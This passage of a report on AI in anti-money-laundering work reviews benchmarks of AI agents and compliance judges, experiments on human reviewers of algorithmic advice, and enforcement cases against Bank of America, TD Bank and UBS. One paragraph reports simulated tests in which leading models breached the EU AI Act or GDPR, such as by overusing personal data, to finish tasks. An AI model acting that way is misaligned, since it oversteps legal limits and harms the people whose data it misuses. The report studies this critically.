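Not every omission was a mistake. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them moved no money. In the Vulcan Forged case, it left out some payments because it couldn't connect them to the stolen funds after other money had mixed in, and a cautious human investigator might do the same. High scores can also be misleading. About 90 per cent of the transfers in the Uranium Finance file were relevant, so an agent that submitted the whole file would have had an F1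 score of about 95 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent by investigating.

The agent ran only once on each case, and more rounds might have found more of the money. A better model helps with part of the problem. Four models tested on Bybit all had average precision between 87 and 95 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol saw slightly more of the relevant transfers than GPT-6 Astra but kept under 5 per cent of them, while Astra kept 52 per cent of those it saw. None of the four saw more than about 2 per cent of the relevant transfers on average.

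An investigator could reasonably have such an agent follow transfers, as long as someone else decides when the search is complete. The test also began after the most uncertain decision in a bank's workflow. Every case was a known incident, so the agent never had to consider whether the money had a legitimate source, such as a house sale.

### Drafting suspicion reports

*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) says that drafting suspicious activity reports (SARs) by hand is slow, subjective and inconsistent, and that this leads to late filings and uneven quality. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents a system in which several AI agents share the work. One writes the narrative from the transactions, risk indicators and outside information, and attaches confidence scores to its reasoning. Another checks the draft for coherence and compliance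 with reporting rules. An investigator then reviews and revises it.

An automated judge of this kind can catch a missing date or a total that doesn't match the payments, but it can't detect a fact that was never added to the file. A clear, complete and properly formatted report on Marek could pass every check although he had done nothing wrong.

Human jurors judged the open-ended writing in the EQS tests, which is better evidence of quality than an automated judge's scores. EQS Group says drafts used to need heavy editing and now need light review, so older complaints about clumsy AI prose are probably out of date. But a juror who reads only the draft and the task file is not much more able than the automated judge to notice missing facts. A more relevant test would have investigators look into the case themselves first, then count the facts the draft left out.

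On this evidence, software can write the first draft once a person has decided the activity is suspicious. Light review is riskier if nobody has made that decision, because the reviewer may correct the prose of a report the bank had no reason to file.

### Judging whether a file meets a legal standard

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests judgement under an open standard, the EU's AI Act. The researchers had a language model write 120 extracts of technical documentation for invented high-risk AI systems, such as ones for credit scoring and hiring. Each extract concerned one article of the Act, on a subject such as risk management, data quality or human oversight. The researchers steered about a third of the extracts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

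Six people with legal training, including students and qualified lawyers, rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three of them reading each extract. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same extracts on the same scale. The researchers compared each model's rating with the median of the three human ratings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement, at 0.863 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was within one point of the median on all but seven extracts. However, one point either side of a 3 covers everything from probably non-compliant to probably compliant.

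The weaker models tended to be lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the median expert in 54.2 per cent of extracts and lower in only 1.7 per cent. Instructing GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings worse on every other measure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slightly stricter than the experts on average, so this fault may be largely fixed in later models, though firms should still check for it.

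The experts agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.651 on a measure where 1 is full agreement. Three experts rated one extract about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5, where 1 means a violation is very likely. A model that answered 5 would match the median rating. A bank would want to send that file to a senior lawyer, but comparing the model's answer only with the median hides the experts' disagreement.

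Models could use only the supplied material, while the experts could also consult outside sources. Marino and colleagues also point out that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An assessor who finds that a description of human oversight lacks detail would ask to meet the people doing it. The test doesn't allow such requests, so it measures only how well a model reads an extract.

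A model that can assess compliance may still break the law in its own work. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act* describes more than 3,000 tests of 12 leading models in simulated workplaces and consumer services. The scenarios deliberately put the assigned task in conflict with the law, so finishing it could involve breaching the AI Act or the GDPR, for example by using more personal data than necessary. The models complied in between 7 and 54 per cent of the scenarios. Because of this design, the figures don't measure how often agents break the law in ordinary work, but they are a good reason to restrict which data an agent can access, even if it interprets regulations well.

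### Whether compliance can be scored at all

All these tests depend on an answer key, and some people doubt that compliance has one. Wu and van Rooij (2021) called compliance "hard to measure" and "not binary". On this view, a bank can do more or less of what a duty requires, and competent people will disagree about how much is enough, so a score of 87 per cent measures agreement with whoever wrote the answers.

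Marino and Lane (2026) take nearly the opposite position in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, arguing that AI systems are becoming too large and change too quickly for people to assess by hand, so software will have to check compliance continuously and repair any violations it finds. Even having a person test each repair would sacrifice some of the speed that makes the approach worthwhile. To measure progress, they propose a benchmark of complete AI systems, with data, code and logs, in which experts have labelled every violation.

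They acknowledge that this assumes compliance can be encoded and scored against objective answers, and that real grey areas would threaten the project. They also insist that the checking software must receive every relevant fact, since otherwise it may pass a system that breaks the law. Collecting every relevant fact is difficult but conceivable for an AI system, but not for a bank customer, because those facts include Marek's family history.

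*AIReg-Bench*, also led by Marino, used a five-point scale partly because compliance is not binary. Of the 360 human ratings, 193 were a 2, 3 or 4, so readers avoided a firm yes or no more than half the time. But they were rating the probability of compliance, and a 3 may mean that the extract was too short to be sure, which more evidence could fix. Part of the disagreement came from two readers, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, agreement rises from 0.651 to 0.786. Training or a shared guide might bring such readers closer together, though some disagreement would remain. Ratings may also converge once the courts interpret the Act, which they had not yet done.

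The dispute is easier to settle for one duty at a time than for compliance as a whole. Whether a bank filed a report within 30 days has a right answer, so anyone can score it. There may be no right answer to whether a customer's explanation is reasonable, and in that case a high score shows only that the software usually agrees with the experts who labelled the test. That is enough if the firm would have accepted the answer of any one of those experts, but not if it would have wanted a second opinion.

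Before buying software, a bank can check how often its analysts agree with one another. It could ask three of them to decide the same 120 old alerts separately, which would take 120 hours of work in total at 20 minutes per alert. If they agree on nearly all of the alerts, their answers make a fair test for the software. If they disagree on 30, a vendor's accuracy score would mean little for those 30, and the bank would know which kinds of alert most need discussion between people.

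## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Firms that doubt their software's accuracy often have an employee check its decisions. The reviewer corrects some errors but also introduces new ones by overturning correct decisions. In some experiments, the new errors outnumbered the corrections.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error that result, following wrong advice and missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice without a sound reason, and false alarms often cause it.

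Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. One reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 300, and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 95. That leaves 395 errors, so the review helps. If a different reviewer checks the same decisions instead, catching 15 per cent of the errors leaves 425, and wrongly overturning 5 per cent of the correct decisions adds 475. The total is 900, nearly twice as many as with no reviewer.

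Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

The more accurate the software is, the more accurate a reviewer has to be to reduce the total number of errors. If the software gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors can overturn up to about 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions before doing more harm than good. A reviewer who overturns 1 per cent is within that limit. But if an update cuts the software's errors to 100, the same reviewer catches 40 errors and adds 99, so the total rises from 100 to 159.

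This count treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Suppose all 10,000 decisions were to close an alert, and 500 of them wrongly closed a reportable one. At the earlier illustrative figures of $50 to read an alert and $50,000 for a miss, the second reviewer costs $500,000 and prevents 75 misses worth $3.75 million. The 475 harmless alerts they reopen would have to cost more than about $6,800 each to cancel that gain. The bank should keep this reviewer, even though total errors rise to 900. If the decisions were account freezes instead, the same reviewer would unfreeze the accounts of 75 honest customers and 475 money mules.

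### People and software compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

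People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does when closing or escalating an alert. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems tested, so the result applies directly to human-in-the-loop designs.

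When people were better than AI at a task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A bank that accepts this explanation should assign its reviewers to steps that its staff do better than the software.

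The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because taking the higher of two measured scores tends to pick one inflated by luck. The real shortfall may therefore be smaller. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might have meant that the problem was disappearing.

Newer evidence suggests otherwise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also included AI alone, and in those, people with AI fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Most research on working with language models therefore doesn't show whether a firm with functioning software would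 make better decisions by adding a person.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis used a fixed division of work. The finding supports splitting a compliance step between a person and an algorithm rather than having the person repeat all of it, but it is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

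Another reason for caution about the 2026 figures is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, built on a different family of models, checked more. The overall pattern is more credible than any single number because it matches the earlier analysis, which drew on an almost entirely different set of studies.

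### Professionals who knew the advice was biased

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct software that they knew could discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

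The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those hiring earned more if the person they chose had completed more sums, and the lenders earned more if the borrower had returned more money.

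About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair model, while the generic model led its users to discriminate against women and Italians. Human review did not remove the bias, even though the participants knew about it.

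However, even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants ignored much of the advice, but it still influenced them enough to shift their choices against women. Even if a bank's analysts often overrule the software, the bank can't conclude that they do so in the right cases.

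Participants had a financial reason to accept the bias, since most would have earned more by following either model than they did by making their own choices. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and worried that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Analysts who have a daily target for closing alerts and never learn how closed cases turned out are in a similar position.

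### Recruiters with better and worse software

Reviewers may also put in less effort when the software is good. Dell'Acqua explains this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with a model in which checking takes effort, so a reviewer does it only if the chance of a mistake seems high enough. Suppose a reviewer checks whenever that chance exceeds 10 per cent, and that checking always reveals the right answer. If the software is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the reviewer checks every case and corrects every error. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer checks nothing, so more errors remain than with the less accurate software.

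To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select people solely for mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done in a maths test. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three programs, and told those with a program roughly how accurate it was. The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

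| Help given | Program's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker program | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better program | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect program | 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions in this study than those with no AI. The study is nevertheless widely cited as proof that good AI makes people worse at their jobs, and Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book that says the recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with none. The one-point gap between the weaker and better programs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52, so a gap at least this large would appear about half the time if the programs had the same effect). The gap was clearer on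 a score that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant.

Collins doubts that even this result would replicate. Dell'Acqua's instructions gave the two programs different descriptions as well as different accuracy figures, so it isn't clear which the recruiters were reacting to. The difference in time is much more reliable. Recruiters with the weaker program spent about 50% longer on each application than anyone else.

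Collins also points out that the recruiters should have accepted all of the better program's recommendations. The program alone was right 85 per cent of the time, while recruiters using it were right 74 per cent of the time. The figures in the table imply that in every 100 applications they corrected about 8 of the program's 15 mistakes and introduced about 18 of their own. These are rough estimates, because the same calculation for the weaker program implies that recruiters caught 95 per cent of its mistakes, which is hard to believe. Recruiters with the perfect program knew that it was right in over 99 per cent of cases, but they still wrongly overruled it 15 per cent of the time.

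Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That is good advice when a reviewer has nothing to add, as in this experiment, where recruiters could open a few sections of an application and guess a test score but couldn't phone the applicant.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers get little practice at spotting rare errors. If one in 800 of the alerts that software closes is reportable, as in the earlier example, an analyst who rereads 18 a day will see a reportable one about every 44 working days. An analyst who approved everything unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and probably nobody would notice the exceptions. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had far more reason to stay alert, because even the better program was wrong in about one case in seven.

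High volume makes this worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military that found people are especially likely to skip independent checks under a heavy mental load. Reviewers are therefore most tempted to approve without checking when the bank is busiest, which may also be when a new laundering scheme has produced a surge of alerts.

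Written explanations can mislead reviewers as well as help them. The same paper notes that a language model's fluent explanations make its answers more credible. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided. This may be why the 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to the results, whereas the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that explained itself.

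In Marek's case, an explanation might state that he sent $12,000 to each of four new recipients, which an analyst can confirm in a minute. It might then add, also correctly, that rapid onward payments are typical of money mules, but this doesn't help the analyst decide, because such payments fit an inheritance equally well. *Trusting the Tool* also cites recent work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned the least. An analyst who has read a polished summary of Marek's account may likewise feel sure they understand it.

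Seeing the machine's answer first can distort even expert judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80 per cent but fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy also fell. An analyst who opens Marek's file and sees "0.83, probable mule" may similarly read everything that follows as evidence for that conclusion. Over-reliance falls when reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, but they then have to work through each case themselves, which removes much of the saving.

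### How closely the experiments resemble an alert queue

The participants in these experiments included recruiters, bankers, radiologists and paid online workers, but none were analysts reviewing money-laundering alerts. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so results from one group may not carry over to another.

Reviewing alerts is harder than the experimental tasks in several ways. The recruiters worked for about an hour, received feedback on their first 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. An analyst reviews alerts for years, seldom learns whether a closed alert was harmless, and may have targets that reward speed. Laboratory results that depend on fresh attention or frequent feedback probably overstate how well reviewers do in a bank.

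An analyst also has advantages that participants in these experiments lacked. The recruiters spent 20 or 30 seconds on an application, whereas an analyst may have 20 minutes for an alert. More importantly, the researchers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed the professionals only the information available to the AI. This was meant to make the comparison fair, but it meant that no participant could contribute a fact the model lacked. An analyst who asks Marek about the $60,000 can learn about the house sale. The experiments are therefore good evidence against reviewers who only reread the software's file, but poor evidence against those who investigate. They also can't show whether a second opinion helps when competent analysts would disagree, because scoring requires a known right answer.

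A bank could learn more by randomly hiding the software's recommendation on alerts from some analysts and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. Field experiments in banking are feasible. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports one, run with a large European savings bank, on whether human involvement in AI-based investment advice benefits customers. To determine the right answers, the bank would need to investigate the alerts in its experiment more thoroughly than usual, which is expensive but much cheaper than employing reviewers for years without knowing whether they help.

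### Green's objection and the reply

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows the policy. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and overrule it only when it is wrong, as the policies expect. The policies nevertheless make a faulty system easier to adopt, because officials can point to a reviewer who is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the system then harms someone, the reviewer may take the blame instead of the people who bought or built it.

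Before a public agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny. The agency would bear the burden of proof rather than the people the system might harm.

The usual reply is that review fails because firms arrange it badly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the fuller report on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, still call human oversight essential. They want organisations to stop relying on individual reviewers and build a wider system around them, with guidance on when to override, a way for reviewers to record their reasons, feedback on their own performance and biases, and regular monitoring of the final decisions. The bird experiment supports this reply, since people who were good at the task improved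 on the AI's answers. So does the finding that people and AI do better when they divide the work.

There is still little evidence for the reply. In the experiment, ordinary review performed poorly, but the improved system that Gaudeul and colleagues recommend was not tested. Their proposals came from interviews and workshops. A firm that adopts all of them may still have reviewers who miss most errors, and it won't know unless it measures how many they catch.

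Both sides accept that the usual form of review often fails. They disagree about what an organisation should do until it has evidence that its own review works. Green's answer is not to use the system. This is persuasive for an agency that wants to start scoring benefit claimants but could keep deciding claims without the score. It is harder for a bank to follow, because the law requires banks to look for suspicious activity and no bank could check millions of payments by hand. A bank's older rules also produce errors that nobody reviews, so rejecting a new model would not necessarily protect anyone.

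But his objection applies fully to a bank that defends a model by saying a person checks every decision. That defence is useful only if the bank knows how many errors the person catches and how many they add. Pan, the MongoDB executive quoted earlier, argues in The Business Times that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely change anything. That is a legitimate reason to keep one, provided the bank doesn't also count it as protection against errors.

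## Enforcement cases and public inquiries

Unlike the reviewers in those experiments, who misjudged cases they had seen, Bank of America's investigators often never saw the cases they missed, because the bank used a scoring rule to choose which customers they would review. The bank kept using the rule for years after finding in its own tests that it was faulty.

### Bank of America's 20-point rule

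On 13 October 2026, three US Treasury agencies announced penalties against Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) imposes a $1.2 billion penalty for conduct between January 2018 and July 2025. The OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards that sum, as IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* notes. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, settled with the bank for another $11.6 million.

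The main fault lay in Event Processor, the bank's own transaction monitoring system. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the order, explains that the system gave each alert points, grouped the alerts by customer, and opened a case for an investigator only when a customer's alerts reached 20 points within 13 months. Investigators generally didn't receive single alerts.

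If Marek's bank had used this system and his transfers had scored 12 points, no investigator would have seen them. If he were a money mule who abandoned the account after a week, he would never have reached the 20-point cut-off. Slow, steady activity could also stay below it. A customer who triggered a one-point alert every month would stay at about 13 points, however long the pattern lasted. To reach 20 on one-point alerts alone, a customer would need one roughly every 20 days.

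Grouping alerts is sensible because several weak signals about one customer can mean more to an investigator together than any of them does alone. But it works only if the points given to each factor reflect its risk. The bank's tests repeatedly showed that Event Processor gave some high-risk factors only one point. The 20-point threshold came from "stakeholder judgment", in the order's words, and stayed in place until December 2023.

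When the bank investigated groups that scored just below the cut-off of 20, 38 to 45 per cent led to SARs, which means the cut-off was too high. The industry estimates quoted earlier put false positives above 95 per cent of alerts, so a typical alert that reaches an analyst may be far less likely to produce a report than the groups this bank was ignoring.

The bank's own forecast allows a rough estimate of what it saved. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* reports that the bank expected new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more staff. That is about 21 investigations per person each month, or one per working day. Assuming an investigator costs $120,000 a year, one investigation costs about $470. At a yield of 38 per cent, each SAR from the groups just below the threshold would have cost about $1,200 in staff time. By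 the cost rule set out earlier, ignoring those groups made sense only if a missed report cost less than that.

On the same assumption, 750 people would have cost $90 million a year, or $540 million from January 2018 until the bank changed the threshold. FinCEN concluded that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs, so the assumption at least gives the right order of magnitude. The penalty is more than twice $540 million, but a bank that put its chance of being caught below 45 per cent would still have expected to save money, if it ignored the cost of repairs, the damage to its reputation and the harm to victims of crime.

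### What the bank did with its test results

The bank knew that its system was missing cases, because its validation reports had identified badly chosen weights and high SAR yields below the threshold. But when it recalibrated Event Processor in 2021, it lowered the risk weights overall. It described the exercise in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of SARs.

Every threshold misses some reportable cases. A bank that has measured its losses can decide that the next thousand investigations would find too little to be worth the work. But it must set a limit beforehand, such as a maximum share of sampled cases below the threshold that turn out to be reportable. Otherwise, managers can call any loss permissible after they have seen it. According to Legal 500, Bank of America had no objective tolerance for missed cases during most of the period.

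In 2023 an internal test again revealed gaps in the controls. The bank's then global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat it, and the second test concluded that Event Processor was "working as intended". Repeating a test can be justified, for instance if the sample was too small or the data contained a mistake. But if managers order a repeat only when they dislike the result, they will eventually get one they like. A bank can make that much harder by deciding in advance what would justify a repeat and keeping both results on file.

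After Bank of America finally lowered the threshold, it reviewed earlier activity and found that it should have filed nearly 8,900 more suspicious activity reports (SARs), covering nearly $4 billion. The total may still rise. NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty* reports that the bank must work with an outside firm to look for other suspicious transactions it missed. Altogether, the bank reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions late. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026) adds that over $1 billion of this involved risks that the government treats as priorities, including Chinese money-laundering networks.

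Lowering the threshold created more work but didn't add staff to do it. According to Crowley and Priamursky (2026), two lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, the OCC found that in 2024 the bank had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned. At 18 alerts per analyst per day, clearing it would occupy about 50 analysts for a year, and far more if many of the alerts needed a full investigation. The timing suggests that at least some activity that had gone unreviewed because it fell below the threshold was now going unreviewed in the queue. That is some improvement, because managers and examiners can count the alerts in a queue.

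The OCC also found that from 2019 to 2023, between 18 and 44 per cent of the suspicious activity that the system captured was never investigated. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), from the same law firm, describes the same range as the share of potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no SAR. That would be a more serious failure, because the bank owed those reports, while an uninvestigated alert may be harmless. The roundup attributes the problem to a shortage of investigators and to systems that created no case even when the activity was suspicious, a fault that hiring would not have fixed.

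In December 2024 the OCC (2024) had already ordered the bank to correct its anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes, after finding that it filed SARs late and had failed to fix a known weakness in its customer checks. The OCC also criticised the bank's monitoring models, staffing, internal audit and training. More than a year later the bank was still failing to escalate suspicious activity, and *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that it had completed few of the significant steps needed for an effective programme.

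The underlying mistake was not new. In February 2018, near the start of the period covered by the order, US authorities announced penalties of $613 million against U.S. Bank, largely because it had capped the number of alerts to suit its staffing. U.S. Bank had also sampled activity below its limits, found that it was missing reportable cases, and then stopped sampling. Any large American bank could have read that case and checked its own cut-offs. Bank of America did check its cut-offs, but kept its threshold for almost six more years.

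### One analyst's clearance, reused

The bank's system also released individual payments automatically when an alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. Crowley and Priamursky observe that this can turn an error into a permanent rule without anyone deciding that it should be one.

Even a correct clearance can let a later crime through, as with the suppression rule that muted alerts on Marek's account. A safer rule would also store the fact that justified the clearance. For example, if an analyst clears a payment to Marek's sister because her date of birth differs from that of a listed person with a similar name, the system should reuse the clearance only when the recipient has the sister's date of birth.

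For certain exempt customers, the bank set the points for structuring and some cash machine activity to zero, so no number of these alerts could bring those customers closer to 20 points. The bank had good reason to expect less trouble from some customers, but a low weight would have reflected that just as well and still allowed a large enough pattern of alerts to reach 20 points.

### Money orders that software could have counted

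In other respects, Bank of America automated too little. Event Processor had only limited coverage of deposits of negotiable instruments, such as cheques and money orders, and tens of billions of dollars in such deposits by high-risk customers went effectively unmonitored. The bank didn't distinguish money orders from other instruments.

Two of its customers ran online car auctions. Between October 2020 and May 2025 they received more than 680,000 money orders, which formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million. The groups averaged about $3,000, the amount at which identification rules for money orders apply. Many of the orders had consecutive serial numbers and round amounts. The pattern fitted a known scheme in which criminals use illegal proceeds to buy cars and export them.

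Software can find consecutive numbers and totals just under $3,000 among 680,000 documents almost perfectly, while people do this badly. The task has a clear procedure, and anyone can check the result. The bank would have needed a person only afterwards, to work out whether the auction companies had an innocent explanation.

People did reach that step with one of the two companies. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing its accounts, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases and the bank's inability to understand where the company's funds came from. The team that managed the relationship objected, calling the company "a large and valued client". In March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead of closing the accounts. Account closure is one of the judgements that most clearly belongs to people, and people made it here, but a group with an interest in the revenue prevailed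 over the compliance staff. The FSB's requirement that reviewers have the authority and incentive to intervene was not met.

For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with something outside its own monitoring, such as a subpoena or a police inquiry. This share is a useful warning sign for any bank because it is easy to calculate. If outsiders keep asking about customers the software had not flagged, the software is missing activity that others can detect. But the measure works only for crimes the police have already noticed, and by then the bank's report is too late to tell them much.

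### Fixed rules, and a second firm that relied on them

Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI. They describe automated systems that followed fixed rules written by the bank's investigators. They argue that if readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check carry greater risk.

That may be true of AI in general, but this case doesn't show it. The bank's staff understood Event Processor well enough to test it and find the fault, but management left the fault in place. A learned model with a threshold of 0.8 could miss just as many cases in the same way, and the same sampling would reveal it. Opacity makes a fault harder to explain and repair, but a bank can measure how many reportable cases its model misses without understanding the model.

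Jarvis (2026), in *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, reports that the case alerted compliance officers to two weaknesses, a lack of empowered in-house investigators and poor oversight of monitoring technology. The bank responded that it had "invested billions of dollars in technology and dedicated thousands of employees" to fighting financial crime, according to KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026). Both claims could be true, but neither addresses the problem that investigators couldn't examine cases the software never opened.

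Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, also relied on Event Processor because it had delegated most of its Bank Secrecy Act work to the bank's programme. In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, fined Merrill $7.5 million over missed SARs, as InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports. The SEC's findings cover April 2020 to September 2024, and Merrill neither admitted nor denied them.

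Sharing one monitoring system within a group is efficient and may well be better than letting each subsidiary build a poor one. But a bad setting then affects every firm that relies on the system, and a subsidiary that has handed over most of the work may have few people left who could notice the problem. Merrill could have sampled its own customers' unescalated alerts without running a separate monitoring system.

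FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, discussed earlier, would reserve serious enforcement for "significant or systemic" failures, but it was unclear whether a badly set threshold would count. Six months later, the U.S. Treasury announced that the action against Bank of America included the third-largest penalty in its history. That should discourage banks from treating a bad threshold as a minor technical defect. However, the case also involved ignored tests, a staff shortage and an earlier order, so it doesn't show what would happen to a bank that set its threshold badly but found and corrected the mistake itself.

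### TD Bank and payments that no system watched

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges including conspiracy to commit money laundering, and paid about $3 billion in total. According to the US Justice Department, TD's managers expected the budget for financial crime compliance to stay flat each year, even as the bank's profits and risks grew. The department called this a "flat cost paradigm".

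TD Bank saved money partly by leaving payments out of its monitoring system. From January 2018 to April 2024, it excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries American payroll and bill payments. As a result, 92 per cent of the bank's transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of them brought large amounts of cash into branches and gave gift cards to employees. Staff at several levels recognised that this looked like money laundering.

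TD therefore monitored too little and did too little about what its employees noticed, rather than delegating too much judgement to software. Software would have been needed to monitor the excluded payments, since nobody could read $18.3 trillion in transactions by hand, but people needed to act on the branch staff's suspicions. Bank of America and TD made different design mistakes, but both let the compliance budget determine how much suspicious activity they would find.

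A narrower gap led to another penalty in 2026, when FinCEN fined the broker-dealer UBS Financial Services $125 million. Troutman Pepper Locke calls it the largest Bank Secrecy Act penalty ever imposed on a broker-dealer. The firm had failed to repair faults in its automated monitoring that a 2018 order had already identified, and more than 50,000 foreign currency transfers worth over $10 billion went unmonitored. FinCEN also found hundreds of suspicious transactions that the firm had not reported accurately and on time, according to Miller & Chevalier. Such a gap is hard to detect from inside the system, because a transfer that never enters it gets no score and can't appear in a sample of low-scoring alerts. To find the gap, the firm has to compare all its payments with those the system received, which software can do every night.

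### A compliance officer without software

The New York branch of the Industrial Bank of Korea, a much smaller operation, provides some of the clearest evidence for automation. Its only compliance officer reviewed transactions by hand, warned management that this was inadequate, and asked for more staff and an automated system, but didn't get them in time.

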